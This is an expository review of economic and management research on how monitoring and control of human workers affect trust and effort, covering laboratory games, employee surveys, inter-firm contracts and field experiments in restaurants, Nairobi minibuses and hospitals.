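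In Dirk Sliwka's 2007 model, employees infer how their colleagues behave from how closely the manager monitors them. Some people in the model are selfish and others are always fair, but "conformists" are fair only if they believe that enough others are. A manager usually knows more than a new employee about how the staff behave, so if she checks every expense claim, the new employee may conclude that padding claims is normal and start to pad his own. Control should therefore affect newcomers most, because long-serving employees can judge their colleagues' honesty better from experience than from the manager's checks.

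Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2003 that agents may take monitoring or incentives as a signal about the task or their own ability. A trainee whose supervisor watches him closely may infer that she doubts he can do the job, and lose confidence. A large bonus might suggest that the work is unpleasant. This explanation applies only when the employer knows something the employee doesn't. It probably explains little of Falk and Kosfeld's results, because giving away points takes no skill and agents knew as much about the task as principals did.

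In Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson's 2008 model, people behave well partly to impress others, and they care more about impressing someone they think well of. A principal who imposes controls may reveal that she is not generous herself, and the agent then cares less about her opinion of him. By this logic, the more employees admire a manager, the more she has to lose by imposing petty controls.

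Psychologists have long argued that people also value autonomy for its own sake and enjoy work less when they feel someone else controls it. Unlike the signals, a loss of autonomy should hurt people no matter who is responsible for it.

| Explanation | What control changes | Where it should do most harm | Does the harm remain if an outside rule imposes the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The agent's view of what the principal thinks of him | Where he expected trust | No |
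| Other people's behaviour | His estimate of how many others behave well | Among newcomers | Only if the rule reveals how others behave |
| Task or ability | His confidence or interest in the work | In unfamiliar work | Only if the rule-maker knows more than he does |
| Esteem | How much he wants to impress the principal | Under a respected principal | No |
| Autonomy | His freedom to decide | Where control is most intrusive | Yes |

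The version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment in which the minimum came from outside counts against autonomy as the main explanation, at least for mild controls. But a rule against giving fewer than 10 points barely restricts someone who wants to give 30, and a camera over his desk might restrict him much more. Ploner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which the experimenters made people give some of their $20 to charity. After adjustment for the different minimums, people gave slightly more when the compulsory part was $2 than when it was $5, even though no principal had distrusted them.

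This evidence makes it hard to choose between the signalling theories. The models of Sliwka and of Ellingsen and Johannesson both allow an outcome in which some principals trust and some agents punish control. But Ploner and colleagues point out that both also allow the standard outcome, in which control benefits the principal. Both models are therefore consistent with the different results in Zurich and Trento.

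### Does it matter who is watching?

Frey's argument implies that anonymous strangers should hardly mind control, yet Falk and Kosfeld's participants were anonymous strangers. Dickinson and Villeval tested the argument more directly. Their agents did a real task on a computer, tracing a curve as high as they could, and their principals chose the probability of an audit. In some sessions, the principal faced a different, anonymous agent each time. In others, principal and agent introduced themselves first, stayed paired and knew they could discuss their decisions afterwards.

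Dickinson and Villeval found that most agents worked harder when the principal monitored more, even in pairs who had met. A significant proportion also reached the target when the principal chose not to monitor at all, so there was some voluntary effort that monitoring could reduce. They found signs of this crowding out only when the pair had met, the principal's earnings rose with the agent's output, and she monitored more than was optimal under the theory.

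At the recommended audit rate of 50%, an agent facing a curve of average difficulty already has enough reason to reach the target, so further audits can only annoy him. The condition about the principal's earnings also makes sense, because he could see her audits as enforcement of a reasonable standard when she received a fixed fee, but as greed when she profited from his output.

This supports Frey's view that crowding out requires a personal relationship, but not his expectation that crowding out usually dominates in such relationships. The finding is also fragile, because another version of *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* reports "no strong support for the crowding-out hypothesis".

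Meeting someone changes several things at once, including anonymity and the chance of being reproached later. In *Incentives and Group Identity*, Masella, Meier and Zahn (2012) kept everyone anonymous and varied only whether the two players belonged to the same group. They divided 128 students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each group discussed quiz questions in an online chat, and the group with the better score won a prize. The students then played a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game in which agents had 24 points and the minimum was 1.

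Agents gave more to members of their own group, but control reduced giving by about the same amount in both cases, from an average of 6.1 points to 4.9 within groups and from 3.4 to 2.5 between groups. Masella and colleagues explain this similarity by two opposing effects that roughly cancelled out.

Among agents who had something to withdraw, 21% expected a principal from their own group to control them, compared with 57% for a principal from the other group. Control therefore disappointed agents more often when the principal was from their own group. Agents who had not expected control cut their transfers by 2.2 points, while those who had expected it cut them by about 1. But agents with the same expectations reacted more strongly to control by an outsider. Those who had expected control cut their transfers by 1.3 points if the principal was from the other group and by 0.4 if the principal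 was from their own.

The researchers didn't assign these expectations at random, and they asked about them after the agents had chosen their transfers, so the explanation is less certain than the averages. Still, the importance of expectations fits the distrust theory well. It also suggests that a firm that has always read expense claims may cause less resentment than one that suddenly starts.

### When people accept control

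Kessler and Leider examined when control leaves the principal worse off. In their version of the game, 464 participants took turns as principals and agents, with a minimum of 4 points. Before the players in each pair knew their roles, they could agree that whoever became the agent would give 40 points. The agreement was not binding, but it raised transfers considerably.

In pairs without an agreement, most agents gave 4 points or less anyway, and the minimum helped the principal or made no difference. In pairs with an agreement, the minimum lowered the average transfer from 28.9 to 23.7 and the share of agents who kept to the agreed 40 points from 56% to 41%. Control therefore did harm when people already had an understanding and the principal then acted as if they didn't. When Kessler and Leider raised the minimum to 10, the loss shrank to about one point and was no longer significant, as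 the calculation with g and d would suggest.

Some people minded the minimum much more than others. Participants who rarely imposed it as principals gave about 4.5 points less when someone imposed it on them, while those who often imposed it hardly reacted. The difference remained when the researchers classified people by their first decision as principal and looked only at their later behaviour as agents. A manager who favours close checks may therefore underestimate how much her staff dislike them, because she wouldn't mind them herself.

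Kessler and Leider also tested whether agents accept a restriction more readily when it applies to everyone. In two versions of the game, one player decided whether to impose the minimum before the pair knew who would be the agent. A minimum that could apply only to the other player lowered transfers from 31.9 to 22.8. A minimum that would apply to whichever player became the agent lowered them by only 2.3 points, which was not significant. Kessler and Leider conclude that control does not reduce transfers when the restriction is shared. Their regressions make this less certain, because the estimated loss is 2.3 points under the shared minimum and 2.9 in the ordinary one-sided game, and the main difference is that the first estimate is less precise.

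The evidence on consent is stronger. In the last version, the minimum applied only if both players asked for it. In pairs with an agreement, agents gave 22.2 points on average to a partner who had asked for the minimum and 19.8 to one who hadn't. Some of this gap came from agents who wanted the minimum and punished partners who refused it, perhaps because someone who won't promise even 4 points seems likely to give nothing. When neither player asked for it, agents gave 27.0, so the most generous pairs included many who saw no need for control. But an agent who had asked for the minimum gave far more when his partner had asked for it too. Players could therefore accept the 4-point minimum as part of a bargain when both chose it, even though it looked like an insult when one imposed it on the other.

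## When does control strengthen trust?

Many management researchers argue that control often makes people trust each other, or their employer, more. In the terms of the effect question, dT/dC is positive. This claim is more plausible than the experiments on hidden costs suggest, because in a real workplace the employee is vulnerable too.

### How control could build trust

Verburg, Nienaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Organizational Control Systems in Employees’ Organizational Trust*, argue that controls can raise trust by protecting employees from arbitrary treatment. Suppose a firm has no written policy on expenses, and a manager paid for one colleague's £110 dinner in March but refused to pay for a £70 one in April. An employee who now takes a client out for £90 may have to pay the bill himself. A written limit of £100 would restrict him, but it would also let him predict what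 the manager will do. Verburg and colleagues add that good controls suggest an organisation is competent and able to keep its promises.

A limit on losses can also make a manager willing to trust someone she hardly knows. Say that an employee with his own client budget brings in £200 a month if he is trustworthy, and steals the whole budget, B, if he isn't. If she is 60% confident in him, giving him the budget pays when

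0.6 × 200 > 0.4 × B,

which means when B is below £300. She should refuse him a budget of £500 but can give him one of £250. If a few honest months raise her confidence to 90%, the largest worthwhile budget rises to £1,800. The limit doesn't stop him from stealing the £250, so his honesty tells her something about him, whereas correct claims under announced checks would not. A patient thief could still behave well until the budget was worth stealing.

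An employee can learn about a manager from how she enforces a rule. If she rejects her best friend's claim for a £130 dinner as firmly as she rejects the employee's, he has some reason to believe in her integrity. Researchers call this procedural fairness, which means reaching decisions in a fair way, whatever the outcome, so an employee can lose a claim and still think the procedure was fair.

Checks can also protect honest people from suspicion. If £400 disappears from a cash box that ten people can open, all ten are suspects, and a log of who opened it may clear most of them. Lumineau and colleagues complain that traditional sociology focused on how formal control undermines trust and ignored how it can help trust by reducing fears of abuse.

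An agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game could get none of these benefits from control, because he was not at the principal's mercy, needed no guidance and could not be wrongly accused. The game is a good test of the harm control can do, but it leaves out most of what an employee might gain from it.

### Rules that help and rules that coerce

*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) reviews dozens of studies of written rules, which have produced contradictory results. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more written rules were associated with more stress, more absences and less job satisfaction, but among forest rangers and physicians, more formal procedures were associated with more satisfaction. In a study of technical professionals, rules exposed them to more conflicting demands but also clarified their jobs, and the gain in clarity was large enough that they felt less alienated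 overall.

Adler and Borys think the results conflict because researchers had measured how many rules an organisation had and paid too little attention to what kind. They distinguish enabling rules, which help employees master their tasks, from coercive rules, which are management's attempt to force effort and compliance. An enabling expense rule might list what a decent hotel costs in each city and say whom to call when every hotel at that price is full. A coercive one might require a written justification for every taxi and dock the employee's pay if the form is late. Both are process controls, so a survey that counted written rules would score them the same.

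The distinction builds on the work of the sociologist Alvin Gouldner. In 1954 he contrasted rules that serve both managers and workers, such as safety rules, with rules that let one side punish the other, such as bans on taking company property for personal use. Adler and Borys found this contrast too crude, partly because Gouldner classified rules by their subject.

Their own version could easily become circular. If a rule counts as enabling because employees like it, then employees like enabling rules by definition. To predict anything, a researcher has to classify the rule before asking employees about it, for instance by whether it contains information they need to do the work. An older objection, which Adler and Borys discuss, is that employees will welcome efficient procedures only if they share some of the employer's goals. For example, even a perfect guide to hotel prices is of little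 use to an employee who doesn't care what the firm spends.

### What employees report

Weibel, Den Hartog and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Controls Impact Employee Trust in the Employer?*, surveyed 582 managers and professional employees from a range of European organisations. Those who reported more control also trusted their employer more. The answers fitted a model in which control affects trust through employees' views of the organisation's fairness and prestige. In this model, employees who report more control see the organisation's procedures as fairer and its prestige as higher, and both views are associated with more trust.

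In a separate set of interviews, Weibel and colleagues heard that controls can undermine trust when they are inconsistent or too rigid, or when they reward untrustworthy behaviour. For example, a target for the number of client dinners might lead staff to entertain people who will never buy anything. The interviews covered Britain and the more rule-minded Germanic countries. According to Verburg and colleagues, managers in both regions mostly associated control with trust, although managers run the controls and so have some reason to think well of them.

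Verburg and colleagues repeated the survey in Singapore, where they expected people to accept hierarchy and therefore control. They got answers from 105 employees of professional services firms and from each employee's supervisor. The employees rated their organisation's controls and how much they trusted it, on five-point scales. The supervisors rated how well the employees did their jobs and how much they did beyond them, such as helping overloaded colleagues.

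The table separates output control, process control and normative control. Normative control is close to Ouchi's clan control and covers peer pressure and discipline for people who violate shared values. Each coefficient compares employees who report different amounts of one form of control but the same amount of the other two.

| Form of control | Coefficient for trust | p-value | Correlation with trust | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with helpfulness |
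|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Process | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Normative | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

An employee who rated one form of control a point higher rated trust about a quarter of a point higher. The effect was similar for all three forms, although the result for output control was not significant at the usual 5% level. The effects were no larger than in Europe, so the supposed preference for hierarchy in Singapore seems to have made little difference.

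The link between control and trust is less well supported than the link between trust and performance. Employees rated both control and trust on the same questionnaire, and the two correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, but control correlates at only 0.09 to 0.25 with anything the supervisor rated. Some of the correlation between control and trust may come from contented employees rating their employer highly on everything. Trust correlates at 0.43 with job performance and 0.48 with helpfulness, even though different people supplied the ratings.

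A bigger problem is that the survey questions barely cover monitoring. Verburg and colleagues measured control using eleven statements from Weibel and colleagues, on matters such as whether employees are clear about their roles, receive feedback and have clear procedures for resolving conflicts. Only one statement mentions monitoring. An employee who agrees with most of them works for a well-run organisation, and we would expect him to trust it at least as much as someone in a chaotic organisation trusts theirs. The surveys are good evidence that people trust employers with clear and consistent controls, but they provide little evidence on whether a manager who starts to read twice as many expense claims will gain or lose trust.

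Neither survey can show whether control or trust came first. Verburg and colleagues asked all their questions at one time, and they acknowledge that employees who already trust their employer may interpret its controls more kindly. One employee can see a £100 limit as a helpful guideline while another sees the same limit as an insult. The employees surveyed in Singapore were also all managers, from junior to top level. Neither survey reached many people who do closely monitored work for low pay.

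### Cooperation that partners can see

Experiments can show whether control or trust came first. In *The effect of control systems on trust and cooperation in collaborative environments*, Coletti, Sedatole and Towry (2005) ran two experiments in which participants played business collaborators who could gain by letting each other down. A strong control system made them cooperate. Each participant then saw the other cooperating, trusted them more as a result, and cooperated more in later rounds.

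Strickland's supervisors credited the monitoring for good work, whereas Coletti and colleagues' participants gave at least some of the credit to their partners. The participants showed what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances.

Another possible explanation is that the control only prevented a loss of trust. People often begin by trusting strangers a good deal, and participants in the groups without a control may have lost that trust when they saw their partners behave selfishly. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have misjudged their partner. Douthit, Garrett and Way (2020), in *New Controls and the Development of Trust*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving some participants experience before the control was introduced. Some had already done the task without the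 control, others had worked with the same partner on other tasks, and others had done the same task with the same partner. Afterwards, each participant could send money to their partner in an investment game, and the amount sent measured trust.

The control raised trust among people with no experience, as in the original study. It also raised trust among those who knew only the task or only the partner, although they should have had a better idea of how people behave without a control. The effect was smaller among those who had already seen this partner do this task without the control. They had watched the partner's behaviour change when the control was introduced, and it was hard to attribute that change to character.

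So a firm may gain more trust from a control that is in place when a team forms than from one it adds later. The higher trust is partly a mistake, however, because the participants, like the manager who announces her checks, should have learned hardly anything from cooperation that the control had made almost inevitable. The mistake may do no harm if trust leads both partners to keep cooperating, but it is harmful if one of them cooperated only because of the control and the firm then removes it.

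A follow-up, *Controls and Cooperation in Interactive and Non-Interactive Settings*, found that the benefit carries over to a different task that has no control, and that it is larger when people work together than when they only observe each other. But all these experiments concern trust between coworkers. Douthit and colleagues point out that a firm's choice to impose a control can still signal distrust and damage employees' trust in the firm. For example, if two salespeople share a client budget and must both file receipts, each may come to think better of the other but worse of the manager who required the receipts.

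### Contracts between firms

Two firms in an alliance have no common boss, so they rely on a contract for much of what rules and supervision do inside an organisation. T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng argued in 1998 that a firm's confidence in its partner has two separate sources, trust and control, and that the effect of control on trust depends on its form. They expected shared norms and values to build trust and formal rules to put it at risk. The surveys of employees don't support that contrast, since formal and normative controls were both associated with higher trust, to about the same degree.

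Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger tested the relation between contracts and cooperation in a 2002 survey about companies' outsourcing of information services. Customers with more detailed, customised contracts also reported more cooperative relationships with their suppliers, and those with both tended to have better results. They suggested that the influence runs both ways, because a clear contract makes it safer to cooperate and partners who have cooperated for years learn what to put in the next contract.

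Cao and Lumineau (2015), in *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance*, combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations. Relationships with more extensive contracts tended to have more trust and stronger norms of cooperation. Contracts, trust and norms also jointly improved performance and satisfaction and reduced opportunism, meaning one partner taking unfair advantage of the other. Cao and Lumineau call this strong evidence that contracts and trust complement each other.

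There is strong evidence that contracts and trust occur together and that both are useful, but this doesn't show that they are complements in the strict sense, where each makes the other more effective. Suppose that performance is 40 with neither a good contract nor trust, 60 with the contract alone, 70 with trust alone and 90 with both. The contract adds 20 with or without trust, so the two are neither complements nor substitutes. Firms might also write longer contracts for their most important partnerships and work harder at those relationships, so that contracts and trust rise together without either affecting the other.

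A second meta-analysis comes closer to the interaction question because it examines when contracts work best. Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp's *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances* combined 82 samples covering more than 15,000 alliances. Contracts worked best when the partner's behaviour was fairly predictable and the business environment was not. Trusted partners are presumably more predictable, so this hints that contracts and trust complement each other, but predictability is a poor measure of trust because a partner can be predictably dishonest.

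The purpose of a contract may matter as much as its length. Lumineau (2017) distinguishes contracts used for control from contracts used for coordination. A clause that fines a haulier for late deliveries is a form of control, while one specifying whom the driver should ring when running late helps the parties coordinate. The distinction is similar to Adler and Borys's between coercive and enabling rules. Lumineau and colleagues mention a study of 125 collaborative projects in which using contracts for coordination was important to high performance.

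Having a detailed contract can also affect a relationship differently from applying it. *Curbing opportunism in logistics outsourcing relationships*, a survey of 247 firms in China, found less opportunism among logistics providers with detailed contracts, but more where the customer applied the contract. The researchers concluded that applying it leads to opportunism. It seems at least as likely that customers apply the contract when a provider has already let them down.

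### How the relation changes over time

Almost all this evidence treats trust and control as fixed amounts. Some researchers instead follow a few organisations for years and find that the relation between trust and control changes. The 2023 special issue of the *Journal of Management Studies* introduced by Lumineau and colleagues contains several such cases.

Robert Capa and other photographers founded Magnum Photos in 1947 as a cooperative of freelancers. Members can easily exploit such a cooperative by using its reputation and bargaining power while looking after only themselves. The Journal of Management Studies research summary *Is there a basis for trust* cites the economist Oliver Williamson's view that such groups rarely survive without outside support. Magnum has lasted for more than 75 years, although Rotterdam School of Management's *Interplay between organisational culture and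 strategy* describes it as close to disintegration after Capa's death in 1954.

*Values-based trust as a shift parameter for collective organizing* (Bhardwaj and Sergeeva, 2023) attributes the survival of Magnum, the photographers' cooperative, largely to how it chose its members. Magnum screened applicants for shared values, gave photographers clear rights to their own pictures, and stayed small. Members who had passed the screening could trust each other, so Magnum later had less need for costly formal controls. In Ouchi's terms, input control supported trust, which then replaced some process control. Trust can therefore complement one kind of control and substitute for another in the same organisation. Lumineau and colleagues add that outsiders may find the same practices exclusionary and excessively controlling. The case of one famous survivor also doesn't show how many cooperatives screened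 their members just as carefully and failed.

Swärd, Kvålshaugen and Bygballe followed a client and its contractor. According to BI Norwegian Business School's (2022) summary of the study, critical incidents could lead the two sides to judge the same risk differently, and the resulting tension forced them to decide again what to control and what to take on trust. For example, a check that both firms had regarded as routine might look like an accusation the week after a costly mistake.

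Control can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Hurmelinna-Laukkanen and colleagues studied an organisation where new technology incidentally revealed people's work habits. This monitoring seemed neutral at first, but suspicion could grow into distrust. Trust could begin to recover when people became less exposed to the monitoring.

The fullest account of a deliberate change comes from Denmark, where a government elected in 2011 made trust a theme of public-sector reform. In *Trust and Control in Public Sector Reform*, Vallentin and Thygesen (2017) studied home care in Copenhagen, where about 1,200 employees make 8,700 visits a day, mostly to older people. Before the reform, the city divided the work into 79 services, and carers used a handheld computer to record when they started work, entered and left each home, and had lunch.

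The city replaced the 79 services with 19 "visiting blocks", such as a morning or evening visit of a given intensity, and 21 extra services, and it stopped making carers record their time. A carer could now decide that someone needed a conversation more than a clean kitchen. But carers got no more time overall, and they had to write daily and weekly work plans and report changes in people's needs. Managers were supposed to take a closer interest in the care itself and sometimes watch it in people's homes. The reform replaced one kind of monitoring with others, and it is hard to say whether control fell overall.

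It also moved the conflict to relations with the separate department that assessed what help each person was entitled to. The department's head complained that group leaders were using trust as a "club" to demand more time. By 2016 the department had a new manager with more faith in the carers, the two sides argued less, and there were far fewer corrections to the services people received. Some of the old managers, whom a colleague called "very militaristic", had lost their jobs because they could not adapt. Many low-skilled carers found the new responsibilities very difficult.

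Vallentin and Thygesen conclude that trust and control in home care were complements, and that what counted as either depended on particular encounters between people. The city chose to keep much of its control while extending trust, but the study can't show that each made the other more valuable, because the researchers did not compare the quality of care under different combinations. They interviewed seven people in 2013 and two in 2016, including the mayor, managers and internal consultants, but no carers. They learned about the carers' views mainly from managers and the minutes of meetings. One consultant admitted that carers might not notice that a policy was related to trust unless somebody told them. Carers could see a manager's visit to watch them work as professional support or as a sign of distrust, and the city left each manager to make clear which it was.

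## What happened when workplaces added or removed monitoring?

Copenhagen changed its monitoring, its services and some of its managers within a few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the change in monitoring. In a field experiment, researchers change the monitoring and leave most of the job as it was. They also study people doing paid work, who can lose more if they are caught cheating than people playing a game for points.

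### Call centres and restaurants

Daniel Nagin and three colleagues published an early field experiment in 2002, conducted with a company whose call centres raised donations by telephone. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some, and the company rang a sample of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied how many of the false reports the callers heard about, which made the auditing look strict at some times and lax at others. The company kept checking in the background, so it could count the invented pledges throughout.

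Many callers invented more pledges when the company seemed to be checking less, as agency theory predicts, but a substantial share did not react. Those who did react tended to think the employer treated people unfairly. If a good opinion of the employer roughly measures trust, auditing achieved less where trust was high, which would make auditing and trust substitutes. But the researchers could not assign those opinions at random, and people who habitually cheat may think badly of their employer to justify the cheating.

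Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied theft by waiters in 392 American restaurants from five chains. A waiter can pocket the cash for a drink and cancel the sale, or take an item off a bill after the customer has paid for it. The chains installed software that searched the sales records for the most blatant cases and sent managers a weekly report. The study was not a randomised experiment, but the vendor's installation team moved around the country on its own schedule, so when a restaurant got the software had little to do with how much its waiters stole.

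Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975 a week, more than 120 times the fall in detected theft. Some of the increase may come from stopping thefts that the software was set too conservatively to flag, because a waiter who stops cancelling drinks raises recorded sales even if he serves no more of them. Pierce and colleagues think that waiters also worked harder to replace their lost income. Tips, which averaged 14.8% of the bill, rose by 0.3 percentage points, which fits this explanation because a fall in theft would not itself give customers a reason to tip more.

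Almost all of the improvement came from waiters who already worked there. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave afterwards, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report, so managers probably didn't fire many of them. The other waiters worked 2.25 hours more per week, while those with a record of theft worked the same hours as before. Managers may have given extra shifts to people they now had better reason to trust.

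There is no sign of crowding out here, but it would be unlikely in this job. A waiter who resents the software and serves his tables badly loses tips, whereas a salaried employee could let the same resentment affect his work without losing pay.

### Minibuses in Nairobi

The owner of a Nairobi minibus usually hires a driver by the day and sets him a target of around 3,000 shillings, or $30. The driver keeps any fares above the target. If he hands over only 2,000 shillings, the owner can't tell whether passengers were scarce or he kept the rest. He also has a good reason to take a bumpy short cut around a traffic jam, since it earns him extra fares and the owner pays for repairs.

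Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave about half of the owners an app that showed where the vehicle had been, how long it had run and how it had been driven. Drivers knew about the trackers, but the researchers didn't tell them which owners had the app. Some drivers in the comparison group may therefore have behaved as if their owner had it, which would make the measured effect of monitoring too small.

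After monitoring was introduced for transit drivers in Kenya, repair costs fell by roughly 45%, and profits were up by almost 14% by the fourth month, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). Drivers brought in about as much revenue as before, but they took fewer risks and worked about 10% longer. An earlier version of the study, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), reports that they worked nearly an hour and a half more, on top of a 14-hour day. Owners seem to have lowered the daily target slightly in return, although that change was not statistically significant.

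The results on trust are in the 2019 version, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior*. At the end of the six months, each owner played an investment game like Schweitzer and colleagues' with her driver, and could send him any part of 900 shillings. Owners without the app sent 152 shillings on average, and owners with it sent 34 more (about 22%), though both groups still kept around 80% of the money. Owners with the app were also much more likely to say their driver had become more honest.

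The tracker could clear drivers of unfounded suspicion, even though the Bayesian reasoning about expense claims implies that owners should learn little from the good conduct of someone who knows he may be watched. These owners had started out deeply suspicious, often without grounds. Drivers in the comparison group met the target on only 44% of days, so on most days an owner had to decide whether to believe an excuse. With the app, she could see that a driver who came back with 2,000 shillings had spent 14 hours on his proper route. David Schönholzer told UC Santa Cruz that conscientious drivers had often struggled to convince owners that they had done their job.

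Owners may also have mistakenly credited the driver's character with behaviour that the tracker caused, as the trustors did in Schweitzer and colleagues' games. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to switch off the app, tell the drivers it was off, and see whether they deserved the extra trust.

It is less clear whether drivers came to trust owners more. Owners with the app reprimanded their drivers somewhat more often in the first four months, and less often by the sixth. Six months after the experiment, Kelley and colleagues surveyed the drivers by text message, and 60% replied. Of those, 27% said the tracker had improved their relationship with the owner and 70% said it had made no difference. Nearly all (96%) preferred driving with it. By then every owner had been given access to the data, so the survey had no comparison group, and some drivers may have answered favourably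 to please the researchers who supplied the device.

Kelley and colleagues also used a model of the contract to estimate what monitoring was worth to each side. They estimated that the owner gained about $41 and the driver lost about $31, or 7% of what the job was worth to him, mainly because he had to work longer and drive more carefully. The driver's loss is uncertain, because both sides gained when the researchers fitted the model to more of the experimental results. The estimate also leaves out how unpleasant it is to be accused of theft when business is slow, so a driver could prefer the tracker even if the model shows a loss for him.

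The app also reported speeding and harsh braking, but neither changed. Owners apparently used the information that saved them money and did little about the risks to passengers.

### Managers who refused free trackers

De Rochambeau (2017) offered trucking companies in Liberia free GPS trackers for randomly selected trucks, in an experiment reported in *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*. The trackers raised the average speed of monitored drivers by 58%. According to a summary by PEDL, a research programme on firms in low-income countries, accidents and maintenance costs did not increase, yet managers declined the trackers for 35% of the selected trucks.

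Managers mostly put the trackers on the drivers they trusted least, although on the usual assumptions nobody should refuse free information about a worker. De Rochambeau's explanation is that some drivers are intrinsically motivated, meaning that they want to do the job well for its own sake, and that monitoring can weaken this motivation. The trackers had a harmful effect on the drivers whom managers came closest to leaving unmonitored. According to VoxDev's *How monitoring workers can backfire* (2023), monitoring broke the trust between managers and drivers who had been performing well.

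This is better evidence than the laboratory work on whether people who trust more choose to monitor less. These managers could monitor for free and still chose not to monitor the drivers they trusted, whereas the students who managed virtual teams had to pay for monitoring. But the experiment did not vary trust itself, so the trusted drivers may have differed in other ways, such as working on routes where a tracker was less useful.

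Because managers chose whom to track, the 58% is not what a company would gain by tracking everyone. Suppose that all drivers start at the same speed and that the other 35% would have slowed down by a quarter if their managers had tracked them. Tracking every selected truck would then change the average speed by

0.65 × 58% − 0.35 × 25% ≈ 29%.

Tracking only the 65% whom the managers picked would raise it by about 38%. On these invented figures, tracking everyone is much better than tracking no one, but worse than letting managers who know their drivers choose whom to track.

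Employees can refuse monitoring too. Houeix (2026) studies taxis in Senegal, where a driver pays the car's owner a fixed weekly fee and keeps the rest of the fares. Digital payments save the driver from handling cash but leave a record that the owner might see. Houeix points out that this record can reduce moral hazard among firms that use the technology, but can also discourage people from adopting it. A trial that includes only willing drivers could miss those with the most to hide from owners.

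### What monitoring can cost

Ethan Bernstein's 2012 study of a huge mobile phone factory in China is the best-known example of workers doing better when managers could see less. He arranged for students to take jobs on the assembly lines, and they found that workers had quicker ways of doing some tasks. The workers hid these methods when a manager came near, because explaining them was more trouble than following the official ones for a few minutes. Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines, and output on those lines rose by roughly 10% to 15%.

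He called this the transparency paradox. If workers change their behaviour to look good to whoever is watching, managers who can see everything in a factory may know less about how the work really gets done.

Bernstein removed process monitoring but kept output monitoring, since the factory still counted the phones coming off each curtained line. In Ouchi's terms, a firm can measure the results of an assembly line well, so it loses little when it stops watching the process. Workers behind the curtain could also still see each other. A curtain around a restaurant till would probably have worked out differently. The experiment covered only a few lines in one factory, and some of the gain could have come from workers enjoying special treatment.

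Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann found in a field experiment that monitoring reduced the average performance of remote workers. The drop was concentrated among workers with high intrinsic motivation, which fits de Rochambeau's account of the Liberian drivers.

People can also respond by withholding something the employer isn't monitoring. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. The checks improved accuracy only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but they made students substantially less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring didn't affect theft.

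Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, report that closer monitoring of workers in China improved the quality of their work but led more of them to quit, while higher pay led them to work longer hours and stay. An employer who looks only at the quality of the work will miss the cost of replacing those who quit. If, for example, monitoring makes each worker's output worth £300 more a year and replacing someone costs £2,000, monitoring pays only if it raises the annual quitting rate by less than 15 percentage points.

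One field test found little support for hidden costs of control. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues used data from nearly 3,000 households to study the effort of fundraisers. The workers did return kindness, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did. This counts against the idea that any explicit incentive spoils goodwill. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because a worker can regard a bonus for results as ordinary pay but may feel accused of something when a manager starts listening to his calls. The number of workers was also presumably much smaller than the number of households.

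### When the monitoring stops

Most of these studies compare a workplace with monitoring to one without it, so an employer can't use them to predict what will happen after switching it off. Employees might keep behaving well if doing so has become a habit. If they were only responding to the risk of getting caught, they should go back to their old behaviour. If monitoring has weakened their own reasons for doing the job properly, they could behave worse than they did before it was introduced.

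In 2017, Bradley Staats and three colleagues studied electronic monitoring of handwashing in 71 hospital units. Hospital staff often clean their hands less than half the times they should, which can lead to infections in patients. Electronic badges and sensors recorded whether each person cleaned their hands when required. On average, compliance rose considerably while the system was running. In units that later stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below its level before the system was introduced.

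This is what crowding out would predict, and it gives strong reason to doubt that a few months of monitoring will instil a habit. It doesn't prove crowding out, because the hospitals did not switch the system off at random, and units that stopped using it may have had other problems. Staff may also have taken the decision to stop as a sign that managers no longer cared much about handwashing, even if monitoring had not reduced their own motivation.

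Temporary monitoring can be worthwhile even if it leads to a lasting drop in compliance. Suppose compliance is 40% before monitoring, 70% during it and 35% afterwards. Six months of monitoring would gain 30 percentage points a month, and it would take three years at 35% to cancel that gain. But a hospital that plans to keep the system for only a few weeks should worry about compliance after it is removed.

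In the Nairobi experiment, Kelley and colleagues gave some drivers 600 shillings at the start of the day and took part of it back for each safety violation. Speeding and harsh braking fell. When the researchers stopped paying some of these drivers after a month, speeding returned almost to its old level, with no clear sign that it rose higher. The trackers stayed on the vehicles, so this result shows how quickly the effect of an incentive can fade but provides little evidence about the effect of removing monitoring.

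### Why do the averages show so little benefit?

Psychologists have combined the results of many studies of electronic monitoring, which ranges from software that counts keystrokes to trackers on vehicles. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. An early version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, included 73 samples and 17,512 people. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome.

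| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, early version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | not reported |

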